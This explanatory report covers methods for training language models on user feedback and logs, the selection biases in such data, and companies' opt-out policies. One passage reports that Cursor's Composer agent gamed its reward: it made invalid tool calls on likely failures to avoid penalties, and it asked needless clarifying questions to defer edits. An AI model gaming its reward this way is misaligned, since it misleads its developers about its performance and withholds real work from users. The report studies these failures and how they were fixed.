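Most of the gains are small. Qwen3-4B had by far the largest gain, on AlpacaEval, but lost 1.2 points, about an eighth of its score, on the hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that weaker models are worse at working out what a follow-up implies about the earlier answer. The choice of conversations also matters. When they trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat instead, its AlpacaEval score rose by 1.4 points rather than 2.6, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

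The gains did not come from copying the logged answers, because ordinary fine-tuning on those answers, some of them from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9. This rules out the explanation that fits the eBay study, where the model improved just by seeing more translations. As a further check, training with follow-ups shuffled between conversations would separate the effect of what users wrote from the effect of giving the model any hint at all.

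The method also adapts quickly to an individual user. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who wanted short, casual and simple summaries, the trained model beat the original in over 85 percent of comparisons. The judge was told to ignore factual correctness, so the test measured only style. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a benign follow-up from one meant to steer the model toward unsafe behavior.

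A similar method is already in commercial use. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor trained its 2026 coding model with short hints. For example, when the model tried to call a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point. It then trained the model, for that turn only, to bring its probabilities without the reminder closer to those it had with the reminder. Cursor writes the hints itself, so it doesn't have to trust a user's message.

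### The claim about hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that the method maximizes a reward in the user's mind, under assumptions they call idealized. They suppose that each answer y and reply o have a hidden reward r(x, y, o), and that the user chooses a reply with probability

p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o)) / Z(x, y),

where p(o | x) is how common the reply is in that context and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. They also suppose that the model treats the reply as evidence in the way Bayes' rule prescribes, so that π(y | x, o) is proportional to π(y | x) · p(o | x, y). The average log-ratio for a whole answer then equals r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where r(x, y) is the average hidden reward.

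Z causes a problem because it depends on the answer. If it depended only on the request, it would not affect which answer training favors. Suppose one answer gives the user a reward of 10 whatever they reply, and another gives 0. Then log Z is 10 for the first and 0 for the second, so both log-ratios are zero and training does not favor the answer the user likes better.

The assumption about Bayes' rule is even harder to accept. Suppose the model gives long and short answers to the water question equally often, and users object to 90 percent of the long ones and 5 percent of the short ones. By Bayes' rule, an objection raises the probability that the answer was long from 50 to about 95 percent. The long answer's log-ratio is then about +0.64, so training would reinforce the answer that drew the objection. The method avoids this in practice because the prompt tells the model to use the message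 as guidance, rather than to guess which answer prompted it. The evidence for the method is therefore its benchmark results, which the derivation doesn't explain.

### Limiting what the model learns

Hindsight self-distillation doesn't solve the "order_date" problem. A model that has seen the error message finds "order_date" more likely, and training moves it toward guessing that name for everyone. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to prevent this by sorting the feedback first. Their system, SLIFT, has the model split each message into separate points and label each one by comparing it with the original request:

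- **Fix**: every fully valid answer must meet the point, as with a factual correction.
- **Spec**: some valid answers meet it and others don't. A request for an analogy from the kitchen is an example.
- **Null**: the point gives no usable direction for the original task, for instance because it asks for an unrelated poem.

By this test, requiring the sorting code to run without crashing would be a Fix, and the name "order_date" would probably be a Spec.

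Only Fixes change the model's default behavior. SLIFT trains the model on them by hindsight self-distillation, with an extra penalty, weighted λ, for moving away from the probabilities the model had without the feedback. The resulting target is a normalized weighted geometric mean of the probabilities with and without the feedback. If the comma in the water example has a probability of 60 percent without the objection and 3 percent with it, and stopping is the only alternative, then λ = 1 gives a target of about 18 percent. The penalty shrinks good and bad changes alike, so separating them depends on the sorting.

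Specs train a second component that takes a request and a finished answer and either leaves the answer alone or suggests a revision. Li and colleagues report strong results on MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated feedback, and on Peng and colleagues' WildChat data. But the original model does all the sorting, and if it wrongly labels a demand for flattery as a Fix, flattery becomes the default. The 572 refusal labels show that a few such errors can have a large effect.

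*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su et al., 2026) filters logs by how surprising the feedback is. Its system, UNO, turns complaints into rules. If a user finds a news report about a scientific paper too technical, the rules might be to use plain language and to emphasize the social impact. The model then predicts, from the request alone, which rules a user would want. The "cognitive gap" is the distance between the predicted and actual rules, on a scale from 0 to 1.

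UNO groups similar conversations and treats each group according to its average gap. If the gap is small, it trains a small set of extra weights on preference pairs made from the original and revised answers. It keeps these weights only if a language model judge rates the answers as improved often enough. If the gap is large or the weights fail this test, UNO instead trains a critic to predict what a user would complain about, and the unchanged model uses these predictions to revise its draft.

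The argument again uses Bayes' rule. If a share α of the feedback is good, and good feedback is k times as likely as noise to have a small gap, then noise makes up at most 1/(1 + αk) of the small-gap feedback. With α = 0.5 and k = 10, the bound is 17 percent and the exact share is 9 percent.

The bound depends on the assumption that k is large. Wang and colleagues justify this by treating noise as random. Random noise would rarely match the model's predictions, but systematic bias might match them very well. For example, if a model already predicts that users want praise, a demand for praise will produce only a small gap and pass the filter. A large gap can mean either noise or something valuable that the model doesn't know, and Wang and colleagues accept that a system judging by its own knowledge cannot tell which. They report that UNO beat systems that store past experience and look it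 up on MemoryBench, and they also tested it on Peng and colleagues' data.

### Logs from another model

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in WildChat, so training the Qwen and Olmo models on those conversations was off-policy. A model trained on such logs gets corrections for another model's mistakes, including some it would never make, but none for mistakes that only it makes.

Importance weighting can repair part of this. Suppose an old model gave short answers 90 percent of the time and long ones 10 percent of the time, and users liked 80 percent of the short answers and 30 percent of the long ones. The approval rate in the log is 75 percent. A new model that gives both kinds equally often would get 55 percent. The company can work this out from the old log by multiplying each result by

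w = π(y | x) / μ(y | x),

the answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, μ. Short answers get a weight of 0.5/0.9 and long ones 0.5/0.1, and the weighted average is 55 percent.

This requires the old model's probabilities, which WildChat does not include. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried to approximate them by fine-tuning a model on the logged answers, but doing so made no meaningful difference in early experiments. They therefore applied their formula directly to the logged answers, which they acknowledge gives a biased result.

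Even with the right probabilities, the weights can become very large, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 5 percent higher than the old model did, the answer gets a weight of about 17,000 and can outweigh the rest of the data. PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, therefore limits how much the ratio for each token can affect an update. This makes training more stable but leaves some of the bias.

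Weighting cannot recover how users would have reacted to an answer the old model never gave. In a long conversation, the old model's earlier answers also influenced what the user asked later, so a full correction would have to multiply the weights across turns. Weighting corrects only the mix of answers, so users' bias toward friendly but wrong ones remains.

### Coding tools that retrain on live use

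A company can avoid most of the off-policy problem by collecting new data after every update, and Cursor has published two accounts of doing so. (SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and the product is now called Grok Build; Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the training signal is whether the programmer accepts the suggestion.

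In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so a model that maximizes the reward learns to show nothing when the chance of acceptance is lower than that. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step.

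The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions. That is an improvement for them, although acceptance doesn't show whether the code was correct.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer tasks and is trained with rewards based on how users respond to its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports an A/B test of Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. The post gives no margins of error. The first two measures are close to what the training rewards, and faster responses may explain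 part of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups. Before each release, Cursor runs the new version on a fixed set of tests to catch any serious decline.

Composer also learned to game the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make invalid calls, which avoided a negative reward. If success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a discarded example counts as 0, an invalid call has a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50 percent. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

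The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to put off risky ones by asking clarifying questions. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, and the rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't changed the formula. Both behaviors relied on the neutral reward for doing nothing. This had made Tab work well because staying silent was often the right choice, but Composer's users had asked it to do work.

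Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that live training makes it harder for a model to get away with gaming the reward, because real users notice when a tool doesn't help, and each trick in effect becomes a bug report. That holds only if users' dissatisfaction lowers the reward. It didn't when Composer made broken calls, because these kept its failures out of the training data. Cursor caught the agent asking too many questions by monitoring how often it edited code.

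## Who talks to a model and who rates it

All of these methods learn from the reactions in the log, and some people contribute far more of them than others. Suppose 20 percent of a chatbot's users rate 10 percent of the answers they get, the other 80 percent rate 1 percent, and everyone gets the same number of answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the first group gets 200 and rates 20, while the second gets 800 and rates 8. The first group therefore supplies 20 of the 28 ratings, or 71 percent. If people in that group also use the chatbot three times as much as everyone else, their share of the ratings rises to 88 percent.

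A selection effect is a difference between the people or conversations in a dataset and those it is meant to represent. In training data from a chatbot, it builds up in stages. People decide whether to use the product, what to ask and how often, whether to carry on after a bad answer, and whether to react. The company then decides what to keep. A group's share of the final data is proportional to

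n · m · r · k,

where n is the number of people in the group who still use the product, m is the number of answers each of them gets, r is the share of answers they react to, and k is the share of those reactions that the company keeps. Because the stages multiply, a group that falls short by half at each of the four ends up with a sixteenth of the weight it would otherwise have had.

### Who uses chatbots, and for what

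The most detailed evidence about ChatGPT's users comes from OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10 percent of the world's adults were using it by July 2025. Quartz reported from the same study that about 80 percent of users had typically masculine first names at launch, but that by June 2025 more than half of weekly users had typically feminine ones. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of users at more than 1 billion.

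OpenAI now publishes monthly statistics on messages that adults send from its consumer plans. A language model sorts a million messages a month by topic, and OpenAI infers gender from first names. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, gives these shares:

| Percentage of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1 | 21.4 |
| Practical guidance | 26.1 | 28.1 |
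| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5 | 4.6 |
| Images and other media | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| Related to work | 51.6 | 32.2 |
| From users with typically feminine names | 42.2 | 51.8 |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3 | 30.6 |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The youngest adults still send about eleven times as many messages as the oldest, although the two groups make up similar shares of the world's adults. Users write in a broader mix of languages than they used to. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, and that the number of users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia.

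OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that these statistics probably understate business and technical use, because they leave out business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Some of the fall in programming may be programmers moving to Codex. The statistics also leave out people who opted out of training, which makes them a better guide to OpenAI's potential training data than to its users. The exact levels depend on the sample. Chatterji and colleagues found that non-work use rose from 53 percent to more than 70 percent in the year to June 2025. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the newer series it rose from 48.4 percent in July 2024 to only 67.8 percent by September 2026.

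Claude's users are different. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude. About 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US workers, and these fields accounted for a similar share of Claude's use. Anthropic doesn't present the survey as representative. It excluded people with fewer than five sessions, so the respondents are probably more expert than Claude's users as a whole.

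The survey also shows why a company can't infer who its users are from what they ask. Managers were 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions.

### Heavy users and people who leave

Heavy users supply more of the data and also ask for different things. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Those who used it on 26 days or more wrote more complex messages, made more professional requests and seemed to complete more tasks than those who used it on ten days or fewer.

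Hicke and Tomlinson found little sign that light users become more like heavy users as they learn. People who became heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes in any one person's habits. A company therefore can't assume that its heavy users' logs show what light users will eventually want.

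The finding about completed tasks is weaker than the rest. GPT-4o-mini labeled whether each task was complete, and its labels matched those of two human annotators on only 52 and 39 percent of a test sample. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that agreement on typical conversations would be 72 and 81 percent. They treat the label mainly as a sign of how concrete the user's task was.

Some people rarely use a chatbot because they gave up on it. Judging the chatbot only by the people who stayed is a mistake called survivorship bias. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 equally active users and gives good answers 90 percent of the time to half of them and 50 percent of the time to the other half, for an average of 70 percent. If 300 people in the second half leave, the average among the remaining 700 is 79 percent. The model looks better although it hasn't changed, and the people it serves badly now supply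 29 percent of the conversations, down from 50 percent.

Survivorship can also reverse the result of an A/B test. Suppose a new model gives good answers 92 percent of the time to one group of 500 users and 30 percent of the time to another group of 500. It is worse overall, at 61 percent. But if 400 people in the second group leave before rating anything, the average among those who remain is 82 percent, and the company may well ship it. The company can avoid this mistake by comparing everyone who was given each model, including those who left, and counting leaving as an outcome.

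The same bias may affect comparisons between new and experienced users. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that people who had used Claude for longer were more likely to get successful answers, and credited the habits and strategies they had developed. Part of the difference could instead come from unsuccessful users leaving. That would fit Hicke and Tomlinson's finding that users' habits were stable, although they studied another product two years earlier.

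Users who stay can also make up a larger share of the data over time. OpenAI found that people sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they had at the start. That figure excludes accounts that sent nothing in their first 28 days.

### From conversations to training examples

Most WildChat conversations have only one turn, according to *WildFeedback* (2024), so a method that learns from the user's next message can use only the minority of conversations in which the user wrote one.

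How many messages users write depends on the product and the task. In Anthropic's June report, the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds, while the median session that did so in Claude Code, its coding agent, had a single human prompt. That leaves a dozen follow-up messages to learn from in the chat and none in the agent session. Conversations about tasks from well-paid occupations also had about 1.5 times as many turns as conversations about tasks from low-paid occupations. If a company turns every follow-up into a training example, a marketing manager's task will usually yield more examples than a clerk's.

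Explicit ratings are even more selective. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, write that most ratings come from people who are either very satisfied or very dissatisfied. They cite a commercial system where 34 percent of ratings were positive, although an estimated 83 percent of answers were good. If both figures are right, users were nine or ten times as likely to leave a rating when an answer was bad as when it was good. The case comes from an earlier publication describing their own method.

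The company's own choices can reduce these imbalances or add to them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues set a limit of 200 requests per user, so a customer who had sent 5,000 counted no more than one who had sent 200. Other filters exclude people unintentionally. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, used only the English conversations in WildChat because its tools were built for English, which excluded about half of the collection. Morandi and Viswanathan sorted requests into topics automatically and discarded 49 percent of their data because the requests resembled too few others to form a topic, a rule that removes unusual requests first.

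### Who is in the public datasets

Much of the research on learning from users relies on WildChat, so it matters who its users were. *WildChat* (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT through Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that users needed no account and faced looser limits than on ChatGPT itself. This may have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted to see what prohibited content they could get. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) suggests that the setup may also have favored people who are comfortable with technical interfaces. WildChat's users may therefore not be typical speakers of the 68 languages it covers.

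Hicke and Tomlinson tested how unusual these users were by comparing them with Copilot's. The table gives the average share of a user's conversations on each subject:

| Subject | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
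| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat over-represents "power" users. That explains only part of the gap, because even WildChat's light users did far more creative writing than Copilot's heavy users. Free access with few limits may explain some of the rest. WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled form of their internet address, so some of its "light users" may be heavy users who changed networks. Its later months also contain many near-identical requests, such as requests for translation, that seem to come from automated programs.

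Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) makes a seemingly opposite complaint, that public datasets lean toward casual use. Both can be true, because WildChat can look expert compared with Copilot, whose users mostly looked up facts in 2024, and casual compared with Claude, which many people in 2026 use for long programming tasks.

LMSYS-Chat-1M has a narrower origin, and its users were often testing models. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), its million conversations were collected through a demo of the Vicuna model and through Chatbot Arena, and they involve 25 models and up to 210,000 IP addresses. The dataset has little information about who its users were.

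PRISM, published by Kirk and colleagues in 2024, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants answered questions about their backgrounds, then talked to 21 models and rated the answers. The researchers also drew samples meant to match the populations of Britain and the United States. This approach reached people who would never have visited Chatbot Arena. But participants talked to the models because they were paid, and the researchers steered some conversations toward values and controversial subjects. PRISM is therefore better evidence of how different people judge answers than of what they would ask on their own.

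### Correcting the data with weights

If a company knows how likely each answer was to get a rating, it can correct for some answers being more likely to be rated than others. Inverse-propensity weighting does this by giving each rating a weight of one divided by that probability. If an answer had a 1-in-50 chance of being rated, its rating counts 50 times.

Suppose a chatbot gives 500 answers about coding, 80 percent of them good, and 500 about personal problems, 40 percent of them good. Users rate 10 percent of the coding answers and 2 percent of the personal ones, regardless of quality.

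| | Good answers | Ratings | Positive ratings | Weight | Weighted positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 400 of 500 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Personal problems | 200 of 500 | 10 | 4 | 50 | 200 |

The raw ratings are 73 percent positive (44 of 60), but the weighted ratings give the correct figure of 60 percent (600 of 1,000). However, weighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a few ratings. If one of the ten ratings on personal problems changed from negative to positive, the estimate would rise by five percentage points.

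The correction worked because, within each topic, users were as likely to rate a good answer as a bad one. When the chance that a rating is missing depends on what the rating would have been, statisticians call the data "missing not at random". Suppose 400 of 500 coding answers are good, and users rate 5 percent of the good answers and 20 percent of the bad ones. The log then contains 20 positive and 20 negative ratings, a response rate of 8 percent. Weighting each rating by 1/0.08, or 12.5, gives an estimate that 50 percent of the answers are good, when 80 percent are. The right weights would be 20 for a positive rating and 5 for a negative one, but the company could calculate them only if it knew how many answers were good.

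To measure how far off user ratings can be, Morandi and Viswanathan simulated users who rated some of about 10,000 answers that GPT-4 had scored, 62.5 percent of them as good. When the chance of a rating depended only on the topic, weighting the ratings gave an estimate within 0.2 points of that share. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond, the estimate was 26 percent from the raw ratings and 38 percent from the weighted ones, still about 25 points too low.

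They got closer by adding rough assumptions about user behavior to their statistical model, namely that users rate about 7 percent of good answers and are typically 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad one. The estimate rose to 55 percent, with a range of 38 to 72 percent. But they had programmed the simulated users to rate 7 percent of good answers on average, so the first assumption already matched the simulation. They argue that a company can get such figures from its feedback without checking any answers but, as with thanks, the number of ratings alone doesn't show how often users rate good and bad answers.

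Weighting can't correct for people who never appear in the data. Their chance of appearing is zero, so the formula would divide by zero, and they have no ratings to weight. Suppose people would have made another 500 requests in a language the chatbot doesn't support. Its true success rate across all 1,500 requests would be 43 percent if it answered 10 percent of these well, and 70 percent if it answered 90 percent well. The log is the same in both cases, so the weighted estimate stays at 60 percent. To estimate the true rate, the company has to find some of these people and ask them, as PRISM did, or test the model on their requests.

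### Learning from a product's actual users

A company could object that a product should learn from the people who use it, and for a specialized tool this is largely right. The programmers who accept or reject Cursor's suggestions will also get the next ones, so making the data resemble the general population would make the tool worse.

Even then, the company should adjust the ratings before using them. In the example at the start of this section, the fifth of users who were three times as active received 43 percent of the answers but supplied 88 percent of the ratings. They should have 43 percent of the influence if every answer matters equally, or 20 percent if every person does, and neither principle justifies 88 percent.

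A model's actual users also change over time. People whom earlier versions drove away are no longer among them, and those who arrive next may differ from current users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot's overall use changed mainly because later users behaved differently from earlier ones. A company that had tuned ChatGPT to its July 2024 requests would have given programming, mathematics and data analysis about three times the weight they had in consumer use by September 2026.

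The objection is weakest when the model is also used by people whose conversations it wasn't trained on. If OpenAI trains a model on consumers' reactions and also sells it to law firms, whose data it leaves out by default, the lawyers get a model shaped by what consumers like. Consumers may prefer a warm, confident answer where a lawyer needs one that lists the exceptions. Public datasets such as WildChat raise the same problem, since researchers use WildChat to train and test general-purpose models. Hicke and Tomlinson warn that such models and tests may not suit the average chatbot user, who is more likely than WildChat's users to want help planning a trip and much less likely to want a short story.

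## Opt-outs and how representative the remaining data are

Some people use a chatbot every day but contribute nothing to its training data, because they have refused permission or because their employer's contract rules it out. Their number depends mostly on how the company treats users who never change their settings. Under an opt-in rule, the company trains on users' conversations only after they agree, so it excludes these users, whereas an opt-out rule includes everyone who hasn't refused. A forced choice makes users answer before they can continue using the product. A contractual exclusion is a promise to an organization not to train on its data, and it covers everyone who works there, regardless of their own preferences.

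### The rules in late 2026

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 privacy documents from six American developers for *User Privacy and Large Language Models* and concluded that all six developers train on consumers' chats by default. They needed six documents to work out OpenAI's rules alone. Developers typically exclude business customers' data by default, while consumers have to opt out, if the developer allows it.

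Anthropic, which had trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in, was the last of the six to switch. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on August 28, gave existing users until October 8 to accept new terms and decide whether the company could train on their chats and coding sessions. After that date, they had to decide before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice, while King and colleagues call it a move to opt-out, as does Wheeler (2025) in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Both descriptions are partly true. Users had to respond, but the toggle in the pop-up was already set to allow training, so anyone who just pressed "Accept" agreed to it. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. The new terms covered only new or resumed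 chats.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, made a similar change to its coding assistant, also called Copilot. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained on data from individual plans unless users opt out. It kept the opt-outs of users who had already refused an earlier form of data collection.

Users give up more by opting out of training at some companies than at others. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains how to turn off training without losing past chats. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google ties training to a setting called Keep Activity, which also determines whether Gemini saves the user's chats. With the setting off, Google keeps chats for only 72 hours, so users who want a lasting history have a reason to leave training on.

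Microsoft doesn't train on conversations with people who aren't signed in. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, which cover the chatbot Grok, signed-out users grant full training rights wherever the law permits, while signed-in users can choose whether to allow training. In 2025 the company, then called xAI, said that signed-out users in some regions outside the EU and UK could not opt out.

Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training data and mentions no way to opt out. The Axios article *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out, although Meta promised not to train on chats that users had deleted.

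| Company | Consumer accounts | Business and API accounts | Under 18 | Retention of consumer chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opt-out | Excluded unless the organization opts in | Allowed from 13; a parent can control training on a linked account | No fixed limit (2025) |
| Anthropic | Forced choice, preset to allow | Excluded | Not allowed | 5 years with training, 30 days without |
| Google (Gemini) | Opt-out | Work and school accounts may have separate terms | Opt-in for ages 13 to 17 (2025) | 18 months by default; 3 years if a person reviewed the chat |
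| Meta | No general opt-out; users in Europe can object | No general exclusion stated | Allowed from 13; no separate training rule stated | No fixed limit (2025) |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Opt-out | Excluded | Excluded | 18 months by default |
| GitHub (Copilot) | Opt-out | Excluded | No separate rule stated | Not stated |
| SpaceXSI (Grok) | Opt-out | Excluded unless the customer agrees | Allowed from 13 with a parent's permission | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days |

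Opting out rarely removes all of a user's data from training. At OpenAI and Microsoft, it applies only to future conversations. At OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, users who have opted out put some of their data back into training when they rate an answer, and Google may then include up to the last 24 hours of their chats. Dissatisfied users are more likely to leave ratings, so the little data that remains from people who opted out will probably make the product look worse than they find it. Anthropic may also use conversations it flags for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*

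### How far opt-outs can shift an average

Suppose a share q of all conversations leaves the data. Let S be the average of some quantity among the conversations that stay, and L the average among those that leave. The average over all conversations is (1 − q)S + qL, so a company that looks only at what stayed is wrong by

S − [(1 − q)S + qL] = q(S − L).

Opt-outs bias an average by the opt-out share times the gap between users who stay and users who opt out. Suppose 10 percent of users opt out, all users are equally active, and 60 percent of those who stay prefer short answers, compared with 40 percent of those who opt out. The true figure is 58 percent, but the company measures 60 percent, so the 20-point gap produces an error of 2 points.

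If 10 percent of users opt out, any percentage measured on the remaining users is within 10 points of the figure for all users, because the two groups can't differ by more than 100 points. The opt-outs are also unlikely to change which of two models a company ships. If the remaining users prefer the new model by 1 point, those who left would have to prefer the old one by more than 9 points to reverse the overall result. So the claim that opt-outs make training data unrepresentative is weak if it concerns broad averages and few people opt out.

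Opt-outs can distort the data more for small groups. Suppose therapists make up 1 percent of users and 80 percent of them opt out, while the overall opt-out rate is 10 percent. Their share of the remaining users falls to 0.22 percent. In a product with a billion users, that still leaves two million therapists, which is plenty to learn from. But if the share who prefer a certain kind of answer differs by 20 percentage points between the therapists who stayed and those who left, the remaining data will be off by 16 points for therapists as a whole. Collecting more conversations from the same two million won't reduce that error.

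People can also withhold single conversations. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok have a temporary or private mode that keeps a chat out of training. Someone who leaves training on but uses this mode for questions about an illness isn't counted among users who opted out. The formula still applies, with q as the share of conversations about illness that are withheld, which could be much higher than 10 percent.

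### Why a huge log can mislead

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018), wrote the error in a form that covers any sample:

error = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ.

Here f is the share of the population that is in the data, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across people, and ρ is the correlation between being in the data and the quantity. In a random sample, ρ is zero on average. In the example about short answers, f is 0.9, σ is about 0.49 and ρ is about 0.12, which again gives an error of 2 points.

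The formula uses the number of people only as a share of the population. A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, or 2 points when n is about 600. So if 900 million of a billion users stay, their logs measure this preference about as accurately as a random sample of 600 people would. Meng's example was the 2016 US presidential election, where surveys with a total of 2.3 million respondents (about 1 percent of eligible voters) could be no more accurate than a random sample of 400 if ρ was only 0.005.

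The square root grows as the share of people in the data shrinks. It is 0.33 when 90 percent of people are in the data, 2 when 20 percent are, and almost 10 when 1 percent are. The same correlation therefore produces six times as much error at 20 percent as at 90 percent.

But Meng's formula is about estimating averages, and a model can learn a great deal from people who aren't average. GitHub first trained on the interactions of Microsoft employees, who aren't a random sample of programmers. It reports that users then accepted more suggestions in several languages, but gives no figures. The result is still plausible, because a correction to broken code is useful whoever made it. Representativeness matters more when the training signal is a preference, such as how long an answer should be or when to refuse.

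### Losing businesses and whole countries

Contractual exclusion can remove far more of the data than individual refusals do. Programming, mathematics and data analysis made up 4.6 percent of ChatGPT's consumer messages in September 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that business and API traffic were a third of all OpenAI's traffic and that 40 percent of it concerned these subjects. Their share of all traffic would then be 16.4 percent, and consumer data would understate it by almost 12 points. A 10 percent individual opt-out rate could not cause an error that large, even if everyone who opted out had asked only about these subjects.

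The contracts also influence how people use consumer products. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* permits Copilot on university code only through university-managed licenses, unless staff turn off training on a personal plan and get written approval first. GitHub therefore can't train on any of the university's code, even code from programmers who would have shared it. Other employers with confidential code have the same reason to set such a rule, which would make hobby projects and student exercises a larger share of GitHub's training data.

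Companies can recover some business data. SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs*, for example, mention free credits for customers who allow training. A small startup is probably more likely than a bank to accept this offer, so the conversations it adds won't be typical of business use.

Excluding a country hardly affects a global average if the country is small, but it can remove most of the data in a language. Microsoft does not train on Copilot conversations from Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam. It argues that more varied conversations help its models understand regional languages and cultural references. By that argument, Copilot will learn little from its users about Korean, Vietnamese or Hebrew, since most speakers live in the excluded countries. Portuguese is less affected, because Microsoft can still use conversations from Portugal. Giving more weight to conversations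 with Koreans living abroad would not reliably make up for the loss, since they may well ask about different things.

These exclusions can also be temporary. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) excluded the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) "until further notice". Microsoft's current list of excluded countries no longer includes any of them.

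### Who opts out

None of these companies has published what share of its users opt out, who those users are, or how their conversations differ from other users'. Nor has any company disclosed how much of its training data comes from conversations, or whether it corrects for opt-outs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. One item is disclosure of the five largest sources of usage data that go into a model, and xAI got no credit for it in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*.

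So both q and the gap are unknown, and the best evidence on them comes from other fields. The default makes a large difference to q. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people in an online experiment whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42 percent agreed. When they had to opt out, 82 percent remained donors, and when they had to choose with no default, 79 percent agreed. Most people were willing to donate, so the result with no default was close to the opt-out result. People may be less willing to share their conversations with an AI company, in which case asking with no default could give a result closer to opt-in.

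The layout of a consent request also affects how people respond. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) tested different versions of online tracking consent pop-ups on 40 people. Removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, and Anthropic's preset switch and GitHub's setting under "Privacy" differ from those pop-ups, but the result gives reason to doubt that a low opt-out rate means users approve.

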